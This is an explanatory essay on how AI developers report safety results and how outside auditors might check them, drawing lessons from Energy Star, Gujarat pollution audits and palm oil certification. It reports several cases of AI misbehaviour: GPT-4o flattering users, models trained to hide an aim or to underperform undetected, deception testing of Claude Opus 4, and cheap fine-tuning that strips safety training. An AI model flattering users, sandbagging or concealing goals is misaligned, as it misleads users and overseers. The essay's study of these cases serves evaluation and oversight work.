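Some signs suggest that companies reported more promptly in 2026. Since January, a California law has required developers of the largest models to publish a report no later than the model's release. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and its system card was out soon enough for Mowshowitz to publish a detailed review two days later. But Anthropic usually published on time in 2025 too, so this does not show that the slower companies have changed, and neither the transparency index nor the agent index covers 2026.

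### Models and changes that no report covers

Companies normally publish a system card when they release a model, so an unreleased model may have none. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. It published no safety report on the experimental model. Staufer and colleagues relied on public information, so their index also leaves out internal products.

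Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from some kinds of misuse, since outsiders cannot ask it for help with a weapon. But the model could still damage the company's systems, leak secrets or insert faults into the software it writes, including the code for later models. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards than one on sale. Under environmental law, a factory must report its emissions even if it sells nothing to consumers, because the harm does not depend on a sale.

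Reports also miss changes made to a product after they are published. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had published GPT-4o's system card the previous August, so readers could not have learned of the change from it. OpenAI later acknowledged that its pre-release tests had not measured this kind of flattery.

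A safety report on an open-weight model may not apply to versions that others have altered. The developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can download it, train it further and release the result. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. They found the same weakness in Llama 2, an open-weight model.

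Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, 376 included some safety information, and 106 referred to a policy on acceptable use. The figure of 376 is generous because the researchers searched for safety-related keywords, so a card with one general warning could count alongside a card with full test results. They found that many safety sections warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing a test, an observed failure or the conditions that made failures more likely.

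A model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety-related terms its model card contained, so customer demand does not seem to push developers to document safety. The developer mattered a great deal, and cards for models from Meta and Google contained more such terms than cards for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Chae and colleagues also point out that developers often train a new model on the outputs of an older one, and that the new model can pick up the older one's behaviour, including what it refuses to answer. Cards rarely disclose this in any standard form, so a company that builds a product on the new model cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from, or whether a fault discovered in the older model is likely to affect the product. They propose a "safety card" that names the earlier models, describes the safety training and reports how the model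 behaved in tests. This resembles the records that organic certifiers use to trace grain back to a farm, but nobody yet inspects the records for AI.

### Following one conclusion back to its evidence

Anthropic's September 2026 system card is among the most detailed any developer has published. One of its most important conclusions is that the model does not reach CB-2, the company's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. That conclusion rests on several steps, and readers can check some of them better than others.

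| Step | What Anthropic reports | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Functionally replacing rare expert talent" | Read the definition, but not measure a model against it, because it contains no number |
| Test results | Among other evidence, 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks | See that both exceed 0.80, the level that Anthropic treats as notable, but trust that it ran and scored the tasks properly |
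| Judgment | Below the threshold, "with some uncertainty" | Trust the judgment |
| Consequence | The same biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 | Try the public version and see what it blocks |

The results are hard to check because an ordinary reader could not repeat the tests even with the questions. Fable, the public version, blocks many biological requests, and Mythos is open only to vetted people and organisations. Restricting access makes sense for safety, but it means the people most able to check the results are those Anthropic has approved.

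The reader also needs to know how many times the company ran each task. Suppose it averaged ten runs whose scores typically varied by 0.1. The average would have a standard error of about 0.03, and a score of 0.81 would not be reliably different from 0.80 or even 0.77.

The weakest step is the one from the scores to the judgment. Both scores are above the notable level, yet Anthropic judges that the model remains below the threshold. Both can be true, since a model can do well on set virology tasks without being able to invent a weapon, but the judgment then depends on how Anthropic's staff weighed these scores against everything else. The card gives neither a score that would have reversed the judgment nor a probability that it is wrong. "With some uncertainty" could mean a 2% chance of error, at which a reader might accept the release, or a 30% chance, which would make releasing the model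 a very different decision.

The conclusion about automated AI research has firmer support because it does not rest on Anthropic's judgment alone. Anthropic judges that the model is still well below the level of its human researchers and that the company's progress is in line with earlier trends. It reports that METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, produced findings consistent with this assessment. Readers still have to trust the company's figures on its own progress.

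### Why developers withhold details

Developers have some good reasons to leave things out. A test question detailed enough to show whether a model can help make a weapon may itself help someone make one. A full description of a successful attack on a model's safeguards helps attackers until the developer fixes the weakness. Published questions may also end up in the training data of later models, which would make those models' test scores less reliable.

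Companies also commonly withhold details to protect commercial secrets. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both competition and safety. A competitor could save months of work by learning how a company trained its best model.

Developers tend to withhold more than these two reasons justify. A company can state how many questions it asked, how many attempts the model had, who scored the answers and how much the scores varied without helping anyone build a weapon or copy a model. Readers need these details most when interpreting a score. IBM's 95 points suggest that a company can disclose far more and stay in business, but IBM sells mainly to businesses that want documentation, and it has less to lose than the companies competing to build the most capable models. If a detail is dangerous,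 a developer can show it to an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it.

### When a developer reports bad news about its own model

Some developers publish findings that make their own models look worse, as Anthropic did when it raised its risk rating in the September card. Such findings are more believable than favorable ones because the company has little reason to invent them. They also show that the staff who write the report have some independence from those who sell the product.

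It is less clear how much Anthropic risked by making the admission. The company explains that the change reflects greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It had already disclosed those incidents and discussed the change in a separate risk report in August, so leaving them out of the card would have protected it very little and would have looked evasive. A better test of candour is whether a company reports a serious fault that nobody outside knows about, though outsiders can rarely tell when it hasn't.

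Readers also can't judge a safety report by counting the faults it admits. Suppose one developer runs 50 tests, finds ten faults and reports nine of them, while another runs ten tests, finds two faults and reports both. The second developer hid nothing, and its model looks safer, but its report may be less informative. If customers prefer the shorter list of faults, they reward the developer that tested less.

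Readers can judge whether a report is complete only if they know which tests the developer ran. In 2008, for example, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of antidepressants with the full list that manufacturers had registered with the American drug regulator. Of the 38 trials that the regulator considered positive, 37 had appeared in journals. Of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable, 22 had not appeared and 11 had appeared in a form that suggested success. A doctor who read only the journals would have found 48 apparently successful trials out of 51, and had no way to know that the other 23 existed. An AI developer could allow the same comparison by filing a dated list of its planned safety tests with an outside body before running them, and then accounting for every test on the list.

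## From self-certification to outside verification

A public list of planned tests would show readers which results a developer left out, but they would still have to trust the results it published. Energy Star, the American government's label for energy-efficient products, relied on the same kind of trust for its first 18 years. Most manufacturers measured their own products, sent in the figures and received the label. In 2010 a covert test embarrassed the agencies running the program into requiring outside checks.

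### Fifteen labels for products that did not exist

GAO investigators invented four manufacturers, gave them websites, mailboxes and mobile phones, and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 fictitious products. Energy Star certified 15, refused two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes and a refrigerator within a day. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials told GAO that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures looked plausible. Real companies found two of the invented firms on Energy Star's list of partners and asked to buy from them.

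Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. GAO claimed that Energy Star's designated testing organisation had tested a ventilating fan. Officials checked with the organisation, learned that it had not, and refused the fan. They also refused a light bulb that lacked certification from a designated laboratory. An air cleaner had to meet an ozone safety standard set by Underwriters Laboratories, but GAO left the laboratory's file number blank. When officials asked about the omission, GAO replied by email that the product met the standard, and they approved it without contacting the laboratory. GAO submitted the fourth product, a string of decorative lights, with test results from an invented laboratory and never got an answer.

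The fan and the air cleaner each came with a false claim about an outside body, and officials caught only the claim they checked with the body itself.

GAO had made sure that the figures on every form met the requirements, so its investigation showed that the programme could not detect a lie, but not how often real manufacturers lied. For a separate investigation, *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009), the EPA Office of Inspector General had bought two units each of 60 labelled models of printers, monitors and DVD and audio equipment, which a government laboratory then tested. All the models except one printer met the standard.

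Household appliances did worse. After GAO's report, the Department of Energy bought appliances from shops and sent them to independent laboratories. *Energy Star failings* (Wood, 2010) gave early failure rates of 16% for refrigerators, 18% for clothes washers and 29% for room air conditioners. By September, 24 of the 139 models tested had missed the specification by more than 5% and needed further action (Karney, 2010, *ENERGY STAR Testing*). These results came from a first screening, and some of the models could still pass a second test.

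### What a label tells a buyer

The value of a label depends on how common bad products are and what share of them get it. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 products meet a standard and 95% of those get the label. The table compares a lax check, which 75% of the other 700 products also pass, with a strict one, which 10% of them pass.

| | Lax check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Good products with the label | 285 | 285 |
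| Bad products with the label | 525 | 70 |
| Chance that a labelled product is good | 285 of 810 (35%) | 285 of 355 (80%) |

A buyer who picked at random would get a good product 30% of the time, and the lax label raises that to only 35%. Giving the label to every good product, instead of 95% of them, would raise it to just 36%, so nearly all the improvement comes from refusing the label to bad products.

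The 75% figure comes only from GAO's covert test, in which 15 of 20 products passed. GAO designed those products to look qualified on paper, and nobody knows what share of real substandard products the old system let through.

The result also depends heavily on how many of the products submitted already meet the standard. If 950 of every 1,000 did, even the lax check would produce labels that were right 96% of the time, but a buyer would have a 95% chance of getting a good product without any label. A high share of good products may explain why the inspectors found so few bad printers and monitors in a programme that would certify almost anything.

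The inspectors found signs of this too when they tested 30 units without the label and 18 met the standard. DVD and audio products qualified by using less than one watt on standby, and two of the ten unlabelled units in that group used less standby power than 38 of the 40 labelled ones. The labels were accurate, but the standard was too easy to meet for them to help buyers much.

### Laboratories, certifiers and products bought from shops

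The agencies reacted quickly. *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (Wendt, 2010) reports that by 10 April 2010 they had stopped approving products through self-certification and automated review. Since 2011, before a product can carry the label, an EPA-recognised laboratory has had to test it, and an independent, EPA-recognised certification body has had to review and certify the results. EPA's *2011 Achievements in Brief* counted nearly 400 laboratories, 21 certification bodies and more than 15,000 certified products by the end of the first year.

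Manufacturers may still use their own laboratories. According to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*, even an unaccredited company laboratory can do the testing if it joins a programme in which outsiders witness or supervise the work. This saves manufacturers money but makes the certification body's review more important.

The rules for retesting products already on sale are stricter. Each year certification bodies retest between 5% and 20% of the models in a category, normally in an independent North American laboratory and at the brand owner's expense, according to ENERGY STAR's *Verification Testing of Products*. The brand owner can dispute a failed test before the model loses the label, and EPA publishes the names of disqualified models. Certifiers must choose at least half of the retested models at random, according to the Congressional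 Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program* (2026). They can pick the rest because of earlier failures, high sales or a challenge from a competitor.

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that certification bodies retested 1,218 models in 2023 and that EPA disqualified 74, which it describes as a compliance rate of 94%. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74, though only 132 of the retested models were lights. In all other categories combined, 1,086 models were retested and EPA disqualified 29, a rate of less than 3%. These rates are approximate because some of the disqualified models had failed in an earlier year.

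This 6% isn't directly comparable with the 17% of appliances that failed the government's first screening in 2010, so the difference doesn't show that the reform reduced failures. The 6% covers disqualifications across dozens of product types, after manufacturers have had a chance to object, while the 17% covers provisional failures among seven types of appliance. Repeating the covert test would give a fairer comparison. A fictitious product, such as the petrol-powered alarm clock, would now have to get past a laboratory and a certifier as well as a web form.

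The evidence is better for extra testing where failures are concentrated. In 2013 EPA began requiring more tests of compact fluorescent bulbs from suppliers with poor records, and the disqualification rate for those bulbs fell meaningfully, according to Energy Star's archive of its integrity work.

Manufacturers disagree about whether the checks are worth the cost. Johnson, testifying for the electronics industry on a 2017 reform bill, said third-party certification was costly and discouraged companies from taking part. The bill would have let electronics companies with a good record earn an exemption and keep it unless they broke the rules. The 2023 figures give this proposal some support, since EPA disqualified one computer model in a year when certifiers tested 77. But computers may comply so well because their makers expect the tests.

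By 2025 the industry's public position was milder. In a filing that year, EPA quoted five trade associations, including those for consumer technology and home appliances, as finding the programme's reporting requirements reasonable and not "overly burdensome". Those comments concerned paperwork, and the filing's cost estimate also covers only paperwork, not the laboratory and certification fees that manufacturers pay.

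Energy Star's future now depends on a change of management. In early 2025, news organisations reported that EPA planned to eliminate the programme. In March 2026, the agency instead agreed to hand leadership to the Department of Energy. The two agencies published a transition plan on 28 August, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page, and aim to finish by July 2027. Freedman (2026) reported in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* that an efficiency advocate was encouraged by the department's success with a similar partnership for buildings.

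The move may weaken the standards more than the checks. According to the Congressional Research Service, EPA has not worked on updating specifications since early 2025, although it typically reviewed them once half of the products sold in a category qualified. If ordinary products keep improving and the specifications stay the same, the label will become less informative to buyers each year, even if certifiers do their work perfectly.

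### Who checks AI developers now

AI has no equivalent of Energy Star's certification bodies. Outsiders test some models before release, but they must negotiate with each developer separately over what they may see and publish.

Government testers have had some of the deepest access to AI models. The British and American AI institutes tested the biological, cyber and software abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in late 2024. They published joint reports under their own names but called the findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

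In 2025 the American centre and the British institute also tested safeguards by attacking them. That September, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute saw internal details of OpenAI's biological safeguards and versions of models trained without the usual refusals, and it filed more than a dozen vulnerability reports. The main public account of this work is OpenAI's own, and it summarises the faults without listing them all.

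Private evaluators work under similar limits. METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 for abilities that could let a model speed up AI research, copy itself or sabotage its developer. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered a list of questions about its training, and METR relied on those answers. METR published its own report, but disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it first. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception that year and advised Anthropic against releasing it. Readers learned of that advice from Anthropic's own system card, where Anthropic said it had since worked on the problem.

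In October 2025 Anthropic published a sabotage risk report, in which it argued that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR read the report, including passages withheld from the public, questioned Anthropic's staff and published a review under its own name. It agreed with the conclusion but found some of the arguments weak. A review like this can catch bad reasoning, but it is much less likely to catch a false factual claim, for instance about how much of a model's activity the company monitors, unless the reviewer can inspect the records.

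In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual filters relaxed, and each published its findings in August. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with harmful requests more readily than its own models did. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. A competitor has the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, but it may choose tests that favor its own models. In this case, the results also came too late to affect a release.

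*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers grant more access, they set it out in individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The paper also credits government testers with finding problems that developers fixed before release. Outside checks are therefore useful, but a reader who sees "externally tested" in a system card learns little unless the developer also explains there what the testers saw and whether they could have published a bad result.

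### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit an AI Assurance Level (AAL) from 1 to 4, which indicates how much confidence the audit supports. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, for a limited time | Much of the information that the company supplies | The best of current practice; proposed as a minimum for leading developers |
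| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information | Fewer of the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | That the company is not carrying out a well-hidden deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, with enough checking to detect deliberate deception | Nothing that could hide a deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

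Anthropic's figure of less than 0.01% for circumventing restrictions can illustrate the difference. At the first level, an auditor might test the model and read the company's description of its monitoring. At the second, the auditor might also interview the monitoring staff and reread a sample of the logs, while trusting the company that the logs were complete. At the third, the auditor could compare those logs with other records, such as computing bills. The auditor could rule out a second, undisclosed set of logs only at the fourth level.

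The top two levels are out of reach because it is so hard to prove that something does not exist. The auditor would have to establish that no undeclared model was running on any of the company's chips and that nobody had altered the records of a training run. That requires records the company cannot change and ways to inspect a model without being able to steal it. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summary.

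Qualified people are as scarce as tools. An auditor at these levels would need experts in AI, computer security and corporate governance, and a developer willing to let them look almost anywhere. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow quickly without a loss of quality, but those two aims conflict. Their enthusiasm for auditing should also be discounted somewhat, because several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI or would gain from a market in audits. One works at UL Solutions, which grew out of the laboratory whose standard GAO's air cleaner falsely claimed to meet. Who should pay and supervise such auditors is a separate problem.

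### Passing an audit against a weak policy

Auditors need a standard to check against, and for AI that standard is often the developer's own safety policy. Suppose developer A promises to "consider" the results of its safety tests before each release. Developer B promises 40 specific precautions, including a two-week outside test of every new model, but once gives the testers only ten days. An honest auditor would find A fully compliant and B in breach, although B's customers are almost certainly safer.

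This auditor has made no mistake, and neither did the carbon-credit auditors who approved generous baselines. Verification shows that a company met a document's requirements, so the result can be no better than those requirements.

A developer can also change its policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance before and after the change, and a reader who saw only the verdicts would not know that the requirements had become weaker.

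Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and want auditors to apply regulations and industry best practices as well as the company's own policy. That helps only if the regulations and best practices are more specific than the developers' own capability thresholds, which contain no numbers.

### When a certificate runs out

A refrigerator keeps the design that the laboratory tested, but an AI developer can change its product overnight. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

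Frequent updates can make a certificate wrong even if most of them are harmless. Suppose a developer updates its product every two weeks and each update has a 5% chance of seriously weakening a safeguard. The chance that none of the 26 updates in a year does so is about 26% (0.95^26). A one-year certificate would therefore probably be wrong by the time it expired.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit findings to list the conditions they depend on, and to lapse automatically when one of those conditions no longer holds. A finding about how well a model resists hidden instructions might hold only for a named version of the model, with certain filters on and no access to new tools. If the developer connected the product to customers' email, that finding would lapse, but a finding about how the company protects its model from theft could stand.

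This also suggests checking different things at different intervals. A company's decision-making changes slowly, so a thorough review every year or so may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review, and automated tests can run continuously on the public product. The approach depends on the auditor hearing about changes. If the developer alone decides which updates are important enough to report, the certificate again rests partly on self-certification.

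### What a covert test of AI checks would look like

GAO's method would transfer most easily to certificates for companies. Investigators could invent a small AI firm, write a policy and a set of risk assessments for it, and apply for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. They would learn whether certifiers interview staff and look for the systems described in the documents, or rely on the documents alone. Because the standard does not require certifiers to judge whether a model is dangerous, the exercise would not test their ability to do so.

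Testing the evaluators of advanced models is harder than testing Energy Star, which accepted applications from companies it didn't know. Every evaluator knows the few companies that can build a leading model, so investigators could not invent a convincing new one with a website and a mailbox. They would need a real developer to plant a fault in a model and submit it for evaluation as usual.

Researchers have already run versions of this exercise, though the evaluators knew that they were being tested. In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had four teams try to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. In a later exercise led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team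 trained some models to underperform on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which models these were. The first result supports giving auditors more access, though the second suggests that access may not be enough.

A covert test should include sound models as well as faulty ones, because otherwise an evaluator could score perfectly by failing every model. Suppose an evaluator receives ten of each without knowing it is being tested, and passes seven of the sound models and two of the faulty ones. If only 30% of all models were sound, as in the label example, a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being sound. Twenty models are too few for a precise estimate, and a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally in training. But no AI evaluator has published even a rough figure of this kind for its ordinary work.

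A cheaper version would follow the model of the air cleaner test. A developer, with a government auditor's knowledge, would give its evaluator one false but checkable answer, for example that a filter covers all customers when it covers only some. The auditor would then see whether the evaluator looked for evidence or recorded the answer without checking it. Evaluators could agree in advance to occasional tests of this sort without knowing when they would happen.

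## Who pays and supervises the auditor

A covert test can reveal that an evaluator accepted a false answer, but not why. The evaluator may have been careless, or it may have learned that careful work loses clients. Even a third-party auditor can depend on the company it audits, which usually chooses it, pays it and can replace it the next year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market that worked any other way. An auditor can then attract more business by being known as lenient than by being known as accurate.

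### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year and measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. The plants hired and paid the auditors. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

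In 2009 and 2010, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
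- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

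Near the end, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
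| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. This suggests that reporting improved because the system changed, rather than because better auditors joined it.

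Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those at plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The researchers had good reason to think the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations. The improvement came mainly from cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

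The dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little reason to clean up, even if its auditor reported honestly.

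Every plant in the new system got all the reforms together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered. But no group of plants had every reform except the bonus, so something else could have caused the jump. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for a lenient one even at a fixed fee, and without repeat measurements an auditor could take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors.

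### Factory audits and returning inspectors

In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked exits and barred windows. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the case and examines what influences the results of such audits. It analyses nearly 17,000 inspections by one large auditing company at nearly 6,000 suppliers to international brands.

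Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations when the brand paid them and 5.9 (8% fewer) when the supplier or its agent paid. They reported 4% fewer violations when someone on the team had inspected the same factory before. Better-trained teams reported more violations, and all-female teams reported 6% more than all-male teams.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times, which rules out the possibility that the results differed only because bad factories had different payers. But nobody repeated the inspections, so it is impossible to tell from the data which auditors were right. Payers also were not randomly assigned, although interviews suggested that the choice did not depend on a factory's record.

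The payer's effect was much weaker here than the distortion in Gujarat appears to have been. A plausible reason is that the brands wanted to know about violations to protect their own reputations, whereas the Gujarat regulator considered the audits unreliable and barely reviewed them. An auditor has more reason to be accurate if someone with influence over its future work reads the report carefully. The finding on returning inspectors supports changing auditors regularly, but Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough if the client still picks the replacement.

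### Palm oil auditors

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, an industry-led organisation with some environmental and human rights groups among its members, runs a certification scheme for plantations. Growers choose and pay the certifiers. In November 2015 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group based in London, and its Malaysian partner Grassroots published nine cases of failed audits. According to the EIA's *Dodgy auditors undermine palm oil group’s ‘sustainability’ claims*, auditors had overlooked indigenous land claims, the habitat of endangered species and the risk of trafficked labour, and some had written fraudulent reports that hid violations.

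In one case, the palm oil company First Resources was in conflict with Muara Tae, a village in Indonesian Borneo, and hired university researchers to assess the land. Mongabay's *Greenwashing RSPO audits rife with mistakes and fraud, report finds* (2015) reports that the researchers' documents contained misleading claims, which the certifier TUV NORD Indonesia approved. In all, the campaigners found flawed assessments by about a quarter of the scheme's accredited certifiers.

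RSPO (2015) replied that nine cases, "however serious", could not discredit the whole system, and that two of them involved a certifier that had already lost its accreditation. The campaigners had picked the nine cases, so the sample could not show how often audits failed across 57 certified growers. But the RSPO gave no failure rate of its own. It promised a register of auditors and further checks on certifiers, and about three quarters of its general assembly voted for reform, according to Mongabay's *RSPO pledges reform after NGO exposes shoddy palm oil audits* (2015). The campaigners complained in the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Who Watches the Watchmen? 2* (2019) that the resulting task force had missed deadlines and never met its objectives.

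The scheme later required lead auditors to rotate after two audits, and it considered ways to stop clients paying certifiers directly. Under one model, growers would pay into a central fund, and an independent manager would assign certifiers, favouring those with good records. Consultants interviewed 25 people about the idea. RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee 19th Meeting* (2024) records that 12 of the 15 who worked within the scheme opposed it. Of the ten outside experts, four were in favour, one was against and five were neutral.

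Opponents warned about costs and said the fund might develop its own conflict of interest if it earned a margin on each audit. They also objected that there was too little data to show whether payment by growers affected audits. The lack of data justifies collecting more, but it only weakly supports keeping the current system. In Gujarat, nobody could measure the false reporting until someone repeated the readings. By February 2025 the RSPO had put the central fund on hold.

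### Who checks the certifiers

Accreditation is supposed to catch bad certifiers. The international standard for accreditation bodies, ISO/IEC 17011, calls for them to assess each certifier at least every two years and fully reassess it at least every five. In the RSPO palm oil scheme, an organisation called ASI does this work. Its assessors inspect certifiers' offices and watch some of their audits in the field. ASI can warn a certifier, suspend it or withdraw its accreditation. Under RSPO guidance, a certifier whose accreditation is withdrawn cannot issue new certificates, but its existing ones stay valid for 90 days so that growers can find a replacement.

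ASI does use these powers. A member of the RSPO committee said in 2024 that six of 12 certifiers had faced warnings or suspensions over social issues. ASI also asked the certifier Mutuagung to show why it should keep its accreditation, and Mutuagung withdrew from the scheme. According to RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee 22nd Meeting* (2025), a committee member said that ASI's inspection of Mutuagung's office had uncovered "severe deficiencies and deliberate misinformation". The campaigners had publicly criticized Mutuagung about eight years before it left, in a 2015 report that examined its work on 18 plantation areas.

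Punishing a certifier is harder when there are few others. In early 2025, only two RSPO certifiers were active in Central and South America. After the certifier IBD left the scheme, the grower Naturaceites, which faced allegations of human rights violations, got extra time, partly because certifiers were scarce. RSPO's *Assurance Standing Committee 21st Meeting* (2024) records that the retailer ALDI was dissatisfied with how the case was handled and asked for independent audits.

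The accreditor has a conflict of interest too. ASI is the scheme's only accreditation body, and it earns part of its income from commissions paid by the certifiers it supervises. In 2025 the RSPO planned to appraise ASI in five-year cycles. Under that plan, the committee could recommend ending ASI's contract only after two poor cycles in a row, which would take ten years.

### AI evaluators and the companies they test

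AI evaluators have different sources of funding. The British and American government institutes use public funds. METR relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. Commercial testers such as Irregular, which examines how well models can hack, sell their services to developers.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer for access. A developer that dislikes a report can show its next model to a different evaluator or allow less time for the tests. METR has described its early work with developers as informal pilots and has called for formal arrangements with commitments on access. Some evaluators also do research with the companies they test. In 2025, for example, Apollo Research published joint work with OpenAI on training models not to deceive. Such projects give evaluators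 access they might not otherwise get, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

Contracts can also limit what an evaluator may publish. OpenAI, for example, had the power to approve METR's report on GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI ability, had a similar problem with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions it introduced in November 2024. Epoch did not reveal until December, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark, that OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the questions and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known this. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for transparency. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the questions, and that Epoch was keeping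 some back for an independent check.

People also move between the AI industry and the groups that evaluate it. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Miles Brundage, who led the paper on AI auditing, worked there until 2024. Besiroglu left Epoch in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, which makes training environments for AI developers. Former employees know where to look for faults, and few other people have the skills. But they may have friends at their old company or still own shares in it, and an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it.

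The small number of leading AI developers adds to the pressure on evaluators to please their clients. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants, and a team with that many would lose about 7% of its work if one plant left. An evaluator with four developers as clients, each providing the same amount of work, would lose 25%.

None of this shows that AI evaluators have softened their findings. Apollo's advice against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 suggests that they are willing to report unfavorable results. But nobody routinely repeats a random sample of their tests, so outsiders know as little about their accuracy as the Gujarat regulator knew about its auditors' accuracy before the experiment.

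### Ways to pay and supervise AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard terms, so that developers cannot shop for a lenient one. They also propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction, an accreditation programme, and a body to supervise the auditors. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits, but do not settle on one in their main recommendations. The evidence for these and other remedies varies:

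| Remedy | How it would work | Support |
|---|---|---|
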